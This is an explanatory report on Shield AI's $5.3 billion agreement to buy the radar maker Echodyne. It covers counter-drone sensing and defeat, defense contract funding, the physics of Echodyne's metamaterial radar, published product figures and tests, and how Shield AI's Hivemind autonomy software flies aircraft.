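# Shield AI's $5.3 billion agreement to buy the counter-drone radar maker Echodyne

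## What was agreed, and how drones are detected and stopped

On November 5, 2026, Shield AI, an American company whose software flies military aircraft without a pilot, agreed to buy Echodyne, which makes compact radars that detect and track drones. Shield AI's press release, *Shield to acquire Echodyne in a transaction valued at $5.3 billion* (2026), puts the price at $5.3 billion, but the company will owe up to $500 million of that only if Echodyne meets performance targets. Shield AI expects to close the purchase in early 2027, according to *Shield AI buys radar maker Echodyne for $5.3B at a $28.8B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026).

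### From detection to defeat

Echodyne's radars are one component of counter-drone systems, which detect, track, identify and stop unwanted drones. The military calls these systems counter-UAS, where UAS stands for unmanned aircraft system. The US Army's version for fixed sites, LIDS, combines a radar, cameras, a jammer, interceptors and the command-and-control software that connects them, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Department of Defense Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025).

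A small quadcopter flying at 20 meters per second, about 45 miles an hour, would reach such a base from three kilometers away in two and a half minutes.

The radar first detects the drone by sending out radio waves and picking up the tiny part of their energy that bounces back. The echo's delay gives the distance. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, so an echo from three kilometers away returns after 20 microseconds. The direction of the beam gives the bearing and elevation, and a slight change in the echo's frequency, the Doppler shift, gives the speed at which the drone is approaching. The radar passes these measurements to its tracking software as a single point in the sky.

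That point could be a bird, a truck on a ridge or noise. Tracking helps tell which by linking the point with those that follow. A common tool is the Kalman filter, which predicts the object's next position from its last position and speed, compares the prediction with the new measurement, and moves the estimate part of the way toward the measurement. The estimate moves further when the sensor is precise than when it is noisy. *EchoHawk* (Shulman, 2026) applied such a filter to bearings from a set of microphones, and the same arithmetic works on radar points. The result is a track, which gives the object's position, its speed and its predicted position a moment from now.

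A track is accurate enough to aim a camera, and some radars do this automatically, which the industry calls "slew to cue". The picture then lets an operator identify the object as a bird, a drone or a distant airliner. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, warned in *Unmanned Aircraft System Detection* (2019) that detection systems cannot determine a drone's intent or how much of a threat it poses. Better lenses don't solve this, because a hobbyist who has strayed over the fence and a scout for an attack may fly the same model. A person therefore has to complete the identification, and needs both the picture and the authority to act on it.

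The hand-off to that person is often the weak point, particularly where several agencies guard the same airspace. Before the 2026 World Cup, JBSA News, a US military news site, described an effort in the Washington area to pass tracks from different agencies' sensors to decision-makers, and to give authority to those able to bring a drone down. "We're not there yet, but we're making progress," said Brigadier General Matt Ross, who directs Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF-401), the Pentagon body that leads the purchase of defenses against small drones.

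If the answer is yes, the operator has several ways to defeat the drone:

- **Jamming.** A transmitter drowns out the radio link between the drone and its pilot. The Navy's DRAKE jammer fits in a backpack. What the drone does next depends on its programming: it may land, hover or fly home.
- **Interceptors.** The Army's Coyote is a small radar-guided drone that flies into the path of another and can circle back for a second try. Army officials counted 170 successful interceptions by 2024, the Congressional Research Service reports, though they also said that the Coyote is not necessarily cost-effective against cheap drones.
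- **Guns.** The Marine Corps mounts a 30-millimeter cannon on the vehicles of its mobile system. Soldiers can also shoot at close range with rifles that carry computerized sights.
- **Lasers.** The Army put a 50-kilowatt laser on an armored vehicle and sent four prototypes to the Middle East in February 2024. They reportedly fell short of some expectations there.

The radar or camera has to track the drone throughout, because interceptors, guns and lasers all need its current position. GAO's *Counter-Drone Technologies*, a 2022 brief from the audit agency of Congress, found that few of the systems in domestic use could jam or disable a drone, and that many of those worked only within about 1,000 feet. The quadcopter in the example crosses its last 1,000 feet in 15 seconds. If the radar first detects it three kilometers away, all the earlier steps, including the human decision, have to fit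 into the two and a quarter minutes before that. Detection at one kilometer leaves only 35 seconds. The brief also noted that a drone that is shot down can do damage where it lands, which is one reason a gun is better suited to a desert outpost than to a stadium.

### What each sensor measures, and when it fails

Radar is one of four kinds of sensor in common use. JIATF-401 described what each of them measures in a guide of March 2026, the Department of Defense's *Counter-UAS Operations*. Together with the accounts of their weaknesses by the FAA and Shulman, it gives this comparison:

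| Sensor | What it measures | Main strength | When it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radar | Echoes of its own radio waves: position, speed, rough size | Long range; the drone need not transmit | Very small, low or hovering drones; clutter from the ground |
| Radio-frequency receiver | Signals between the drone and its pilot | Can recognize the model and help locate the pilot | The drone sends no signal, or other transmitters crowd the band |
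| Camera | Visible light or heat | Shows what the object is | Something blocks the view, or the light is poor |
| Microphone | Sound of motors and propellers | Cheap, and hard for an enemy to notice | Wind, noise, distance |

Radar has the longest list of uses, but it has difficulty detecting small drones. The strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so a drone that reflects one-sixteenth as much energy as a larger aircraft must be half as far away to return an equally strong echo. Radars also commonly discard echoes that don't move, because most of them come from buildings and trees, and this can remove a hovering drone too. The FAA flagged this weakness in 2019. Spinning propellers do cause small frequency shifts in the echo, and *EventRadar* (2026) lists such "micro-motion signatures" among the things that radar can now measure.

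Receivers, cameras and microphones only pick up signals, but radar also has to transmit. The JIATF-401 guide calls detection systems "passive", which is therefore wrong for radar. Because radar transmits, an enemy with a receiver can find one that is working, and in the United States each radar site needs its own approval to transmit.

Cameras give the most convincing evidence but are poor at searching. A drone 30 centimeters across and one kilometer away looks about a thirtieth as wide as the full moon. A lens strong enough to show it sees only a small patch of sky, so something else has to direct the camera to the drone. For that reason, the FAA classed cameras and microphones as secondary sensors, which check what radar or a radio receiver has already found.

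Microphones pick up the regular beat of propeller blades. A two-bladed propeller turning 6,000 times a minute produces a tone at 200 hertz and higher tones above it. Sound takes about three seconds to travel one kilometer, and by then the quadcopter has moved about 60 meters. False alarms are a bigger obstacle. In Shulman's tests on recorded audio, a neural network detected 93.8% of one-second drone clips when he set it to raise a false alarm on 1% of clips without drones. A microphone running continuously records 3,600 such clips an hour, so at that rate it would raise about 36 false alarms an hour unless the software also required several detections in a row. Shulman also found that a common testing method overstates how well such systems work. When slices of the same recording appeared in both the training and the test data, a simpler program appeared to detect 93.7% of drones at a 5%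 false-alarm rate, but it detected 87.5% when the recordings were kept apart.

Combining sensors is useful because their weaknesses mostly don't overlap. For instance, radar confuses birds with drones, but a microphone can pick up propeller noise, which birds don't make. *Radar and Acoustic Sensor Fusion using a Transformer Encoder* (2025) paired a radar with a directional microphone outdoors and reported that the combination performed better.

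### Drones that send no radio signal

Radio receivers are attractive because they can detect an ordinary drone without transmitting anything. The drone sends video and position data to its pilot, the pilot sends commands back, and a receiver can pick up both signals. *Distributed Multisensor ISAC* (2025), a paper on using mobile-phone networks to watch low-altitude airspace, calls an active link the easiest thing to detect.

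A drone can operate without that link in two simple ways. It can fly a preset route using waypoints loaded before takeoff. It may receive signals from navigation satellites, but it doesn't need to transmit. Or it can trail a fiber-optic cable that unwinds from a spool as it flies and carries video and commands as light. The pilot keeps full control and a clear picture, and the link emits almost no radio signal. According to JIATF-401's guide, fiber links are becoming more common. In both cases, even a sensitive receiver has little or no signal to detect.

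Radar sends out radio waves and detects their reflections. A drone's motors, battery and frame reflect these waves whether or not the drone is transmitting, so a fiber-optic drone looks much like any other drone of its size on radar. It can still hide behind a hill or in the clutter near the ground.

Jamming is also less effective against radio-silent drones, because they have no radio control link to attack. Jamming satellite navigation may still throw a preset-route drone off course if it depends on the satellites, but a pilot steering by video through a cable can carry on without them. That leaves interceptors, guns and lasers, which all need an accurate track. The spread of silent drones therefore makes radar more valuable, both for finding drones and for aiming at them. Echodyne's radar for this work uses a flat antenna that steers its beam electronically, without moving parts.

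### How defense money reaches a supplier

Several steps lie between a general wanting radars and the manufacturer receiving payment, and news reports often quote figures from the middle of that process as if the manufacturer had already been paid.

Congress authorizes military programs and appropriates money for them in separate laws. An authorization, which normally comes in the yearly National Defense Authorization Act, approves programs, sets policy and names amounts that Congress is willing to see spent, but only an appropriation supplies the money. The military services send in their requests before either law passes. For fiscal year 2025, the Army asked for $280.1 million to buy LIDS and various handheld counter-drone devices, and another $117.4 million for Coyotes, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress can grant more or less than the services ask for.

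The Pentagon then needs a contract, and for counter-drone equipment it often uses an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity (IDIQ) contract, which sets a maximum value, or ceiling, and lets the government place orders later. In May 2026 JIATF-401 gave Perennial Autonomy a three-year IDIQ contract for drone interceptors, with a ceiling of $500 million (Scher, 2026, *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 awards $500 million counter-UAS contract*). Two months earlier the task force had backed a single agreement worth up to $20 billion for shared command-and-control software (Scher, 2026, *Joint Interagency Task Force spearheads contract, unifies drone defenses*). Echodyne also has an IDIQ contract, worth up to $250 million (Swagath, 2026, *Echodyne lands IDIQ contract for US Domestic Shield programme*).

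A contract's ceiling is the most the government may buy under it. The government has no duty to order anything beyond a guaranteed minimum. When it places an order, it specifies the products and the price, and it records an obligation, which is the money it has legally committed to pay. If the first order under Echodyne's contract were for $10 million of radars, the obligation would be $10 million. The remaining $240 million of the ceiling would be available for future orders, but Echodyne might never receive it. Payment normally follows delivery, which can be months after the order.

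Federal law generally bars officials from committing money that Congress has not appropriated, so a supplier with a large contract can still wait for orders because a budget is late. Obligations are a much better guide to a company's sales than contract ceilings, and are usually much smaller.

Private finance has a headline figure that needs similar care. A post-money valuation is the value of a company implied by a funding round, including the money raised in that round. If investors pay $1 billion for a tenth of a company, the sum looks like this:

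- Value before the round: $9 billion. New money: $1 billion.
- Post-money valuation: $10 billion, of which the new investors own 10%.

In this example, the new investors paid only $1 billion in cash. The other $9 billion is the value of everyone else's shares at the new investors' price.

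## 2014–2024: Echodyne develops a cheaper electronically steered radar

Echodyne was spun out in December 2014 from Intellectual Ventures, a company near Seattle that develops and licenses inventions. Bill Gates and Madrona Venture Group led its $15 million first funding round. According to Echodyne (2014), Intellectual Ventures had invented the underlying technology with Duke University and the University of California at San Diego, and Echodyne held the exclusive license to use it in radar. The founders were Eben Frankenberg, a former chief operating officer of Intellectual Ventures who is still Echodyne's chief executive, and Tom Driscoll, a physicist who had directed Intellectual Ventures' work on metamaterials. These are artificial materials that bend or focus waves because of their small, repeated structures rather than their chemistry.

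Echodyne first wanted to help drones avoid obstacles in flight, according to GeekWire, and turned to detecting hostile drones as demand grew, partly because of the cheap drones on the battlefield in Ukraine. The technical problem was much the same in both markets. Echodyne wanted to shrink the flat, electronically steered antenna, which engineers call an electronically scanned array. Fortune (2017) compared the result to the scanning radars in fighter jets, which are far too heavy and expensive to put on a small drone or install in large numbers around a base. Much of the weight and expense comes from the parts that steer the beam.

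### How an ordinary array steers its beam

A dish radar points its beam by turning the dish. A phased array, the usual kind of electronically scanned array, stays still. Its hundreds of small antennas, or elements, all transmit the same wave, and the beam forms in the direction where the crests arrive together.

If every element transmits in step, that direction is straight ahead. To send the beam off at an angle θ, the array has to delay some elements relative to others. Take two neighbors a distance d apart and a target off to the right. The wave from the left element has farther to travel, by d·sinθ, so the right element has to hold its own wave back by the time it takes to cover that distance. Engineers express the delay as a phase, meaning a fraction of one full cycle of the wave. A full cycle is 2π radians, or 360 degrees, and occupies one wavelength λ, which gives:

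phase step between neighbors = 2πd·sinθ/λ

Elements usually sit half a wavelength apart. For a beam 30 degrees to the right, sinθ is 0.5, so the extra distance is a quarter of a wavelength and the phase step is 90 degrees. The delays from left to right are then 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the fifth element is back at 0 because a wave that is a full cycle late is in step again. A beam 10 degrees to the right needs steps of about 31 degrees. The same delays work on reception, where the array adds up echoes from the chosen direction and echoes from elsewhere largely cancel out.

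This requires a phase shifter at every element, a circuit that delays the wave by an amount set by the radar's computer. At 16 gigahertz, half a wavelength is a little over 9 millimeters, so a panel 20 centimeters square has more than 400 elements, each with its own phase shifter. *Electronically steered metasurface antenna* (2021) notes that more advanced arrays often also have amplifiers and other components at each element, which add to the cost and power draw.

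### Steering by switching cells on and off

Frankenberg told Janes, a defense publication, that Echodyne's phased arrays have no phase shifters and steer the beam by turning cells on and off. The company calls the design MESA, for metamaterials electronically scanned array. Echodyne's brochures don't explain how switching can replace the delay that a phase shifter adds to the signal, but *Analysis of a Waveguide-Fed Metasurface Antenna* (Smith, Yurduseven and colleagues, 2017) works through the mathematics for this type of antenna. Smith's group at Duke isn't a neutral source, since Duke's *Metamaterials Commercialization* page lists Echodyne among the ventures that grew out of its research, but the geometry is easy to check.

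A wave enters one end of a channel beneath the antenna's face and reaches each point along it a little later than the one before, so the channel provides a full range of delays. The face holds a row of small resonators, called cells, spaced much closer together than half a wavelength. A cell lets some of the wave leak into the air when its resonance matches the radar's frequency, and almost none when a voltage shifts its resonance to another frequency. To steer the beam, the antenna switches on the cells where the wave has about the right delay and switches off the others.

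The worked example by Smith and colleagues uses a 10-gigahertz antenna. The wavelength is 30 millimeters in air but 12 millimeters in the channel, where the wave travels more slowly. The cells are 3 millimeters apart. If the antenna alternates two cells on and two cells off along the row, the pattern repeats every 12 millimeters, exactly one wavelength in the channel. The waves from each active pair then leave in step, and the beam goes straight ahead.

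If the pattern instead repeats every 15 millimeters, each active group transmits a quarter of a cycle later than the one before it, and the beam tilts by 30 degrees, away from the end where the wave enters. If it repeats every 10 millimeters, the beam tilts 30 degrees the other way, though the antenna has to round the pattern to the nearest cell because 10 is not a multiple of three. The phase-step formula holds in each case. The channel supplies the delay, so each cell needs only a cheap tuning component such as a diode. Boyarsky and colleagues built a related antenna with standard circuit-board manufacturing, and Echodyne also claims to use standard materials and processes.

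The cheaper design gives less control over the signal. A phase shifter can set any delay from 0 to 360 degrees, but a passive cell can cover at most half that range, and its strength changes with its delay. Boyarsky and colleagues found that, as a result, simply tuning the cells toward the ideal delays leaves about half of them idle. The repeated gaps between active cells can create grating lobes, or extra beams in unwanted directions. The radar could then place a truck in one of those beams at the wrong bearing. Designers can suppress the extra beams by packing the cells more densely, slowing the wave in the channel, or, as Boyarsky and colleagues did, feeding neighboring channels at different phases.

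On/off switching reduces performance fairly little, according to calculations by Smith and colleagues. Every antenna leaks some power into side lobes, the weaker beams next to the main one. With on/off cells, the strongest side lobe carried about 5.3% of the main beam's peak power, compared with about 4.5% for an ideal array. The main beam was 3.7 degrees wide, almost the same as with finer control over each cell. The fading of the wave along the channel did more harm. Cells near the entrance drain energy from the wave, so those at the far end have less to transmit, which in one example widened the beam to 4.6 degrees. These figures are for a single row of cells at 10 gigahertz. Echodyne's antennas steer in two directions at higher frequencies, so their penalties may be larger or smaller.

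### Range and accuracy

A less efficient antenna matters because it reduces the distance at which the radar can detect a drone. The radar range equation gives the power P_r that comes back from a target:

P_r = P_t·G²·λ² σ / ((4π)³·R⁴)

Here P_t is the transmitted power and G is the antenna's gain, a measure of how tightly it concentrates that power. The gain is squared because it applies once on transmission and again on reception. R is the distance to the target, raised to the fourth power because the wave spreads out on the way there and the echo spreads out again on the way back. σ is the target's radar cross section, its apparent size to the radar in square meters.

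If the weakest echo that the radar can detect is P_min, the maximum range is:

R_max = (P_t·G²·λ² σ / ((4π)³·P_min))^(1/4)

Range therefore varies with the fourth root of target size. A small drone with a cross section of 0.01 square meters is 100 times smaller than a target of 1 square meter, and the fourth root of 100 is about 3.2. A radar that detects the larger target at 10 kilometers would therefore detect the drone at about 3.2 kilometers. At 40 meters per second, the drone would cover that distance in 79 seconds, while the larger target would take more than four minutes to cover 10 kilometers at the same speed.

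Doubling a radar's transmitter power increases its range by only 19%, and detecting the small drone at 10 kilometers would take 100 times the power. Doubling the antenna's gain increases the range by 41%, so a designer with a limited budget gets more range from a better antenna.

Drones' radar cross sections also vary. *Compact-Range RCS Measurements and Modeling of Small Drones* (2019) describes tests on a turntable in an echo-free chamber at 15 and 25 gigahertz, close to the two bands that Echodyne uses. The measured cross sections depended on the drone's shape and material and on the orientation of the radar's waves. Any published detection range is therefore a typical figure for one model of drone.

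The range also depends on where in the field of view the drone is. *Indoor Ground Testing of a Small UAS Sense and Avoid Airborne Doppler Radar* (Szatkowski, Ticatch and colleagues, 2019) measured this for a MESA radar at a NASA laboratory in Virginia. The paper doesn't name the manufacturer, but the radar's size, weight and field of view match those of EchoFlight, Echodyne's smallest model. At the edge of the field of view, the antenna's gain was 2.6 decibels lower than straight ahead, a loss of 45%. If the receiving antenna weakens as much as the transmitting one, the range there is about a quarter shorter, so a drone that could be tracked at 1 kilometer straight ahead would have to come within about 740 meters at the edge. Other flat antennas have the same limitation. Seen from 60 degrees off to the side, any flat antenna appears half as wide, so even an ideal one would lose about 3 decibels.

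After the radar detects a drone, the next system needs an accurate direction to it. Echodyne specifies an error of less than 0.5 degrees for its larger radar, EchoShield. At 2 kilometers, the drone could therefore be up to about 17 meters to either side of where the radar places it, and as far above or below. A camera whose picture is 50 meters wide at that distance would still have the drone in view, but a gunner firing single shots at a drone 35 centimeters across would need a more accurate direction. Averaging repeated measurements reduces random errors, but it can't correct a constant one, such as a compass heading that the crew has set a degree off.

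Echodyne's short-range model, EchoGuard, gets its accuracy partly from a technique called sequential lobing. Its beam is 2 degrees wide and 6 degrees high, which on its own would locate a drone only roughly. The radar therefore points the beam slightly to one side of the drone, then slightly to the other, and compares the strength of the two echoes. If they are equal, the drone is halfway between the two beam positions. In a product description hosted by the US Commerce Department, Echodyne puts the resulting error at just under 1 degree in bearing and about 1.5 degrees in elevation. The company claims the radar measures distance to within 1 to 2 meters.

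A narrow beam also takes time to cover the sky. EchoGuard's field of view holds about 800 beam positions of 2 by 6 degrees. The radar that NASA tested spent 6.72 milliseconds on each position. At that pace, a full sweep would take more than five seconds, during which a drone flying at 20 meters per second would cover just over 100 meters. EchoGuard may well spend less time on each position, and an operator can restrict the search to a smaller area. Even so, Echodyne's claim in its 2024 brochure that EchoGuard sends thousands of beams across its field of view "in milliseconds" is hard to reconcile with NASA's figure. Spending less time on each position would speed up the sweep but make the Doppler measurement of speed coarser, and the radar needs that measurement to tell a drone from a bird.

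### EchoGuard, EchoShield and EchoFlight

Echodyne introduced its first radar in 2017 and announced EchoShield in October 2021. EchoShield's software prioritized counter-drone work, according to Echodyne (2021). Except for ranges and prices, the data in the table come from Echodyne's 2026 brochure, *Radar for the Future Force*. The ranges for EchoGuard come from its current data sheet, and those for the other two radars come from Echodyne's 2024 brochure, *MESA® Radar Solutions for Defense*. The Phantom 4 is a small camera quadcopter, and the Matrice 600 is a larger drone with six rotors.

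| | EchoGuard | EchoShield | EchoFlight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main use | Short-range, on the ground | Medium-range, fixed or on vehicles | Carried by a drone |
| Band (US) | 24.45–24.65 GHz | 15.4–16.6 GHz | 24.45–24.65 GHz |
| Weight | 1.25 kg | 19.2 kg | 0.82 kg |
| Field of view, width × height | 120° × 80° | 130° × 90° | 120° × 80° |
| Error in bearing / elevation | under 1° / under 1.5° | under 0.5° / under 0.5° | under 1° / under 1.5° |
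| Tracking range, Phantom 4 | over 1 km | 3 km | 750 m |
| Tracking range, Matrice 600 | over 1.4 km | 6 km | 1 km |
| Simultaneous tracks | up to 20 | over 1,000 | up to 20 |
| Price | under $50,000 (older figure) | not given in the brochures | under $50,000 (older figure) |

The price is from Janes, which quoted less than $50,000 a unit for a family of "palm-sized" radars. The article is undated but doesn't mention EchoShield, so it is probably from before October 2021. The price may not apply to EchoShield, which weighs 15 times as much as EchoGuard and uses up to five times the power.

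Other published figures differ. The 2024 brochure lists EchoShield's weight as 17.8 kilograms, and the 2026 brochure lists it as 19.2. Janes gave EchoGuard a range of 900 meters against a Phantom 4, while the data sheet gives more than a kilometer. A blog that Echodyne reposted in 2025 gave a range of 1.5 kilometers against unspecified drones. The longest published range for EchoShield, 12 kilometers, applies to much larger drones. everything RF's *Echodyne Introduces EchoShield®* gives about 3 kilometers for small ones, in line with the company's brochure.

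The range equation gives a rough check on these numbers. EchoShield's range doubles from the Phantom to the Matrice, which implies that the Matrice has 16 times the radar cross section. EchoGuard's range rises only from 1 to 1.4 kilometers, which implies a cross section about four times as large. The drones may reflect the two radars' bands differently, and the company rounds its figures and describes them as typical rather than maximum ranges. The figures are precise enough for comparing the models, but not for planning a base's defenses to the nearest hundred meters.

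For the quadcopter from the earlier example, flying at 20 meters per second, EchoGuard's range gives about 50 seconds of warning and EchoShield's gives two and a half minutes. Covering the whole horizon takes at least three panels of either model. Echodyne says two soldiers can put up a set of four EchoShields on a tripod in under an hour. At the current weight, the four panels total 77 kilograms.

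### Telling drones from birds

A small drone and a bird can have about the same radar cross section, as *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements* (2026) notes. They can also fly at similar speeds and heights. Radar can still tell them apart by how their parts move, so the survey *SoK* (2019) was already too sweeping when it concluded that radar "cannot distinguish between birds and drones".

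The Doppler shift equals 2v/λ, where v is the speed toward or away from the radar and λ is the radar's wavelength. At EchoGuard's frequency, a drone approaching at 20 meters per second shifts the echo by about 3.3 kilohertz. The tip of a 12-centimeter propeller blade turning 6,000 times a minute moves much faster, at about 75 meters per second. Blades on one side of each hub move toward the radar while those on the other side move away, so they spread part of the echo up to about 12 kilohertz above and below the shift from the drone's body, a pattern called micro-Doppler. Birds produce a different pattern because their wings beat more slowly than propellers turn.

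Micro-Doppler also helps detect hovering drones, because their propellers keep turning. But the blades return a much weaker echo than the body, so the detection range is shorter. Echodyne claims EchoGuard can detect a hovering Phantom 4 at about 250 meters, a quarter of its usual range for that drone, and a hovering Matrice 600 at about 500 meters.

Machine-learning software then uses the measurements to classify the object. Developers train a neural network on tracks of known birds, drones, aircraft and vehicles, and it learns which combinations of speed, path, echo strength and micro-Doppler go with each. It then estimates the probability that a new track belongs to a given class. A sample display in Echodyne's 2026 brochure shows a fixed-wing drone more than 7 kilometers away, flying at 52 meters per second, with a probability of 98.1%. EchoShield uses "recursive" neural networks, according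 to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Echodyne’s EchoShield Radar Selected for Trust Automation’s Air Force C-UAS Platform*. Presumably these process a track's measurements in sequence, since several seconds of flight reveal more than a single echo.

According to Echodyne, EchoGuard can track a Phantom 4 at a kilometer but gives a probability that the target is a drone only within about 400 to 500 meters. For the first half of the approach, an operator would see a track that might be a bird. A drone flying at 20 meters per second would be 20 to 25 seconds away when the radar classified it. Echodyne claims that the larger EchoShield classifies targets at its full tracking range, which may be a stronger reason to buy it than the extra distance.

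Any such classifier can mistake a bird for a drone or a drone for a bird. Operators can reduce false alarms by raising the probability required to trigger one, but the system will then miss more drones. Even a low error rate is a nuisance where birds are common. If 300 birds and one drone passed a site in a day, and the software mislabeled 1% of the birds, the guards would get three false alarms for every real one. After a few weeks, they might respond to alarms more slowly.

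Echodyne's brochures give no rate for either error. The company has published a screenshot of EchoShield tracking a drone through a flock of birds, and another from a 2024 military demonstration against drone swarms at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The screenshots show that the radar can work in these conditions at least some of the time, but a buyer would need to know how often it fails.

### Tests by government agencies and others

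The Department of Homeland Security's innovation program was an early tester of Echodyne's MESA radar. It tried the radar over flat ground and scrub like that common on the southern border, then awarded Echodyne $200,000 for a final phase among trees and other vegetation, according to Intelligence Community News' *DHS S&T Awards $200K to Echodyne for Metamaterials Electronically Scanning Array radar*. Tim Bennett, a program manager at the department, praised the design for avoiding phase shifters, which he described as expensive, complex and often heavy. Shephard Media's *Echodyne radars in DARPA programme testing* describes a trial in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, put EchoGuard and EchoFlight radars on rooftops, towers and two tethered balloons over San Diego and flew more than 150 drone sorties past them. Neither article gives test measurements.

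In NASA's 2019 test, Szatkowski and colleagues measured the antenna and also ran metal hemispheres of known size back and forth on a rail, comparing the radar's estimates of their radar cross sections with the true values. For the largest hemisphere, 12 inches across, the radar overestimated the cross section by around 10 decibels, or a factor of ten. The team thought reflections from the hemisphere's edges and the surroundings might explain part of this. An error that large would matter in practice because operators can set the radar to ignore anything below a certain size. However, the test used old software, and later versions improved the tracking.

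Two years later, Szatkowski (2021) listed "poor detection range performance" as a problem in a slide presentation on radars for small drones. Szatkowski did not name the radar, but one group of settings in the slides has the same bandwidth and range resolution as the MESA radar in the earlier test. This is only weak evidence that the MESA radar's range was disappointing.

The most extensive public test took place in Alaska in 2021, with FAA funding. Peterson and Epperson (2021) set up three EchoGuards, two EchoFlights and a competing radar, and staged 245 encounters between drones and other drones or crewed aircraft. They concluded in *Enabling Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line-of-Sight Flight Operations* that the radars generally performed as the manufacturers claimed. They also found that users would need to filter the data carefully to reduce false tracks, and that interference,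 magnetic deviation and the local climate affected performance. Echodyne had claimed in Fortune in 2017 that rain and bad weather did not affect its radar.

This is decent evidence in Echodyne's favor, with two reservations. Peterson and Epperson worked for Vigilant Aerospace Systems, which sells collision-avoidance software that uses data from such radars, so they had an interest in showing that the combination works. They were also testing collision avoidance. A pilot who strays into a drone's path isn't trying to hide, but someone attacking with a drone may fly it low, behind trees or among birds.

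DARPA, NASA and the Alaska team all used the small radars. EchoShield is the most important model for defending bases. The public figures for its range, accuracy and classification are Echodyne's own claims, though the armed forces may have unreleased test results.

### The 2022 funding round and the new factory

Gates and Paul Allen, Microsoft's other co-founder, put more money into Echodyne in 2017. In June 2022 the company raised $135 million, more than twice its previous total. Gates and the Scottish investment firm Baillie Gifford led the round, and Echodyne (2022) also named the defense contractor Northrop Grumman among the investors. Frankenberg told GeekWire at the time that the round brought the total raised to $195 million.

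*Metamaterials Radar Redefines Counter-UAS Economics* (2025), a blog post that Echodyne reposted, gives an undated valuation of $528 million, about a tenth of the price in the Shield AI agreement. If this was the post-money valuation of the 2022 round, investors in that round bought about a quarter of the company for $135 million.

Public figures suggest that sales to the government were still modest. The same blog lists Echodyne's place in a US Army base-security program with a $191 million contract ceiling, under which the Army had received 46 units. It also lists a $20 million contract with Customs and Border Protection, which had deployed more than 30 units. If each Army unit was one EchoGuard at less than $50,000, the 46 were worth less than $2.3 million in total. Some may have been larger systems with several radars, but the value delivered would still be far below the ceiling.

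In February 2026, expecting much higher demand, Echodyne announced a $40 million factory in Woodinville, Washington, with room to make more than 30,000 radars a year. "The only way to defend against mass is with mass," Frankenberg said. The factory opened that July, according to the Daily Journal of Commerce's *Echodyne's $40M radar manufacturing plant comes online* (2026). It covers 86,350 square feet and is near the company's headquarters in Kirkland. Echodyne had 260 employees at the time and planned to add between 100 and 200 jobs at the plant.

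Production had begun by the time the factory opened, but Echodyne still had to move the rest of its manufacturing from Kirkland over the following months, according to IMPO's *Echodyne Opens New Radar Manufacturing Facility in Washington*. The factory could therefore eventually make 30,000 radars a year, but Echodyne has not said how many radars customers have ordered. At $50,000 each, 30,000 radars would bring in $1.5 billion a year, six times the $250 million ceiling of the Pentagon contract that Swagath reported in October. Other demand could come from companies that build the radars into their own products, including Northrop Grumman and Shield AI's competitor Anduril.

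## 2015–October 2026: Shield AI grows from a small drone maker to a supplier of AI pilots

Shield AI's first product was a small drone for searching buildings. Brandon Tseng, a former Navy SEAL, started the San Diego company in 2015 with his brother Ryan, who had sold a wireless-charging business to the chipmaker Qualcomm, and Andrew Reiter, an engineer. Few venture investors wanted to fund military technology then. The founders turned down a $5 million offer because they would have had to give up military work, according to Mathews (2025), in *Shield AI took its drones from the ‘Batcave’ to the battlefield*.

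The drone, a quadcopter called Nova, flew ahead of soldiers into the most dangerous parts of a building to look for ambushes. GPS and radio links are unreliable indoors, so Nova used Shield AI's Hivemind software to find its own way. A timeline in Shield AI's *Hivemind* puts the first combat use in 2018. Israeli forces flew Nova into Hamas's tunnels under Gaza in October 2023. But Ryan Tseng told Mathews that the Pentagon spends relatively little on quadcopters, and the company has since discontinued Nova. In 2021, Shield AI bought a maker of larger aircraft and later adapted Hivemind to fly them.

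### How Hivemind flies an aircraft

Hivemind splits a pilot's work among software modules. Shield AI's *Hivemind Enterprise* lists modules for state estimation, mapping, sensing, object tracking and several levels of planning. Shield AI has published little about the algorithms inside them, but most autonomous robots divide the work into similar stages.

State estimation works out the aircraft's position, speed and orientation, which is hard without GPS. Software can estimate position by adding up the changes in speed that accelerometers measure, but the errors add up too. If a sensor reads too high by a constant amount a, the position is wrong by ½at² after t seconds. An error of 0.01 meters per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, puts the estimate off by 18 meters after one minute and 1.8 kilometers after ten. Cameras can limit this drift. If the software recognizes the same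 rooftop in successive images, it can calculate how far the aircraft has moved. Reiter had worked on guidance of this kind at Draper Laboratory, a nonprofit engineering company, according to *$2.8 billion startup cofounded by Navy SEAL to buy Australian firm* (Beltran, 2024).

The software then builds a model of the surroundings from infrared cameras, radar, satellites and intercepted signals. Such software often stores the model as a three-dimensional grid and marks each cell as empty, occupied or unknown. The software also tracks moving objects, as a counter-drone system does. Echodyne's radars would supply data at this stage if Shield AI combines the two products as it plans.

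The software then plans by choosing a task, such as searching a valley, then a behavior, such as a search pattern, and then a path that the aircraft can physically fly. One standard method scores each possible path and picks the lowest score. Suppose the direct path to the valley is 40 kilometers long, with 10 of them within range of an air-defense missile, and a safe detour is 55 kilometers. If the planner adds a penalty of three kilometers for each kilometer within missile range, the direct path scores 70 and the planner takes the detour. If the penalty is only one kilometer, the direct path scores 50 and the planner takes it. Whoever sets this penalty decides how much risk the aircraft takes.

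Finally, a controller moves the throttle and control surfaces to follow the path, and the cycle starts again with new sensor data. If a missile battery switches on its radar during the flight, the model changes and the planner can look for another path without waiting for instructions over a radio link that the enemy may be jamming.

### What EdgeOS guarantees about timing

EdgeOS, the layer of Hivemind beneath the modules, handles the fast data exchange they need. Shield AI's *Hivemind EdgeOS* (2025) describes two design choices that keep delays short and steady. First, engineers set the modules and their connections in a file before launch, so testers can check the same arrangement that will fly. The widely used Robot Operating System lets modules be added or removed while the robot is running, which makes its behavior harder to predict. Second, modules within one program share memory,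 so a camera module can pass along the address of an image instead of copying millions of bytes. Shield AI puts the resulting delay at a fraction of a millisecond.

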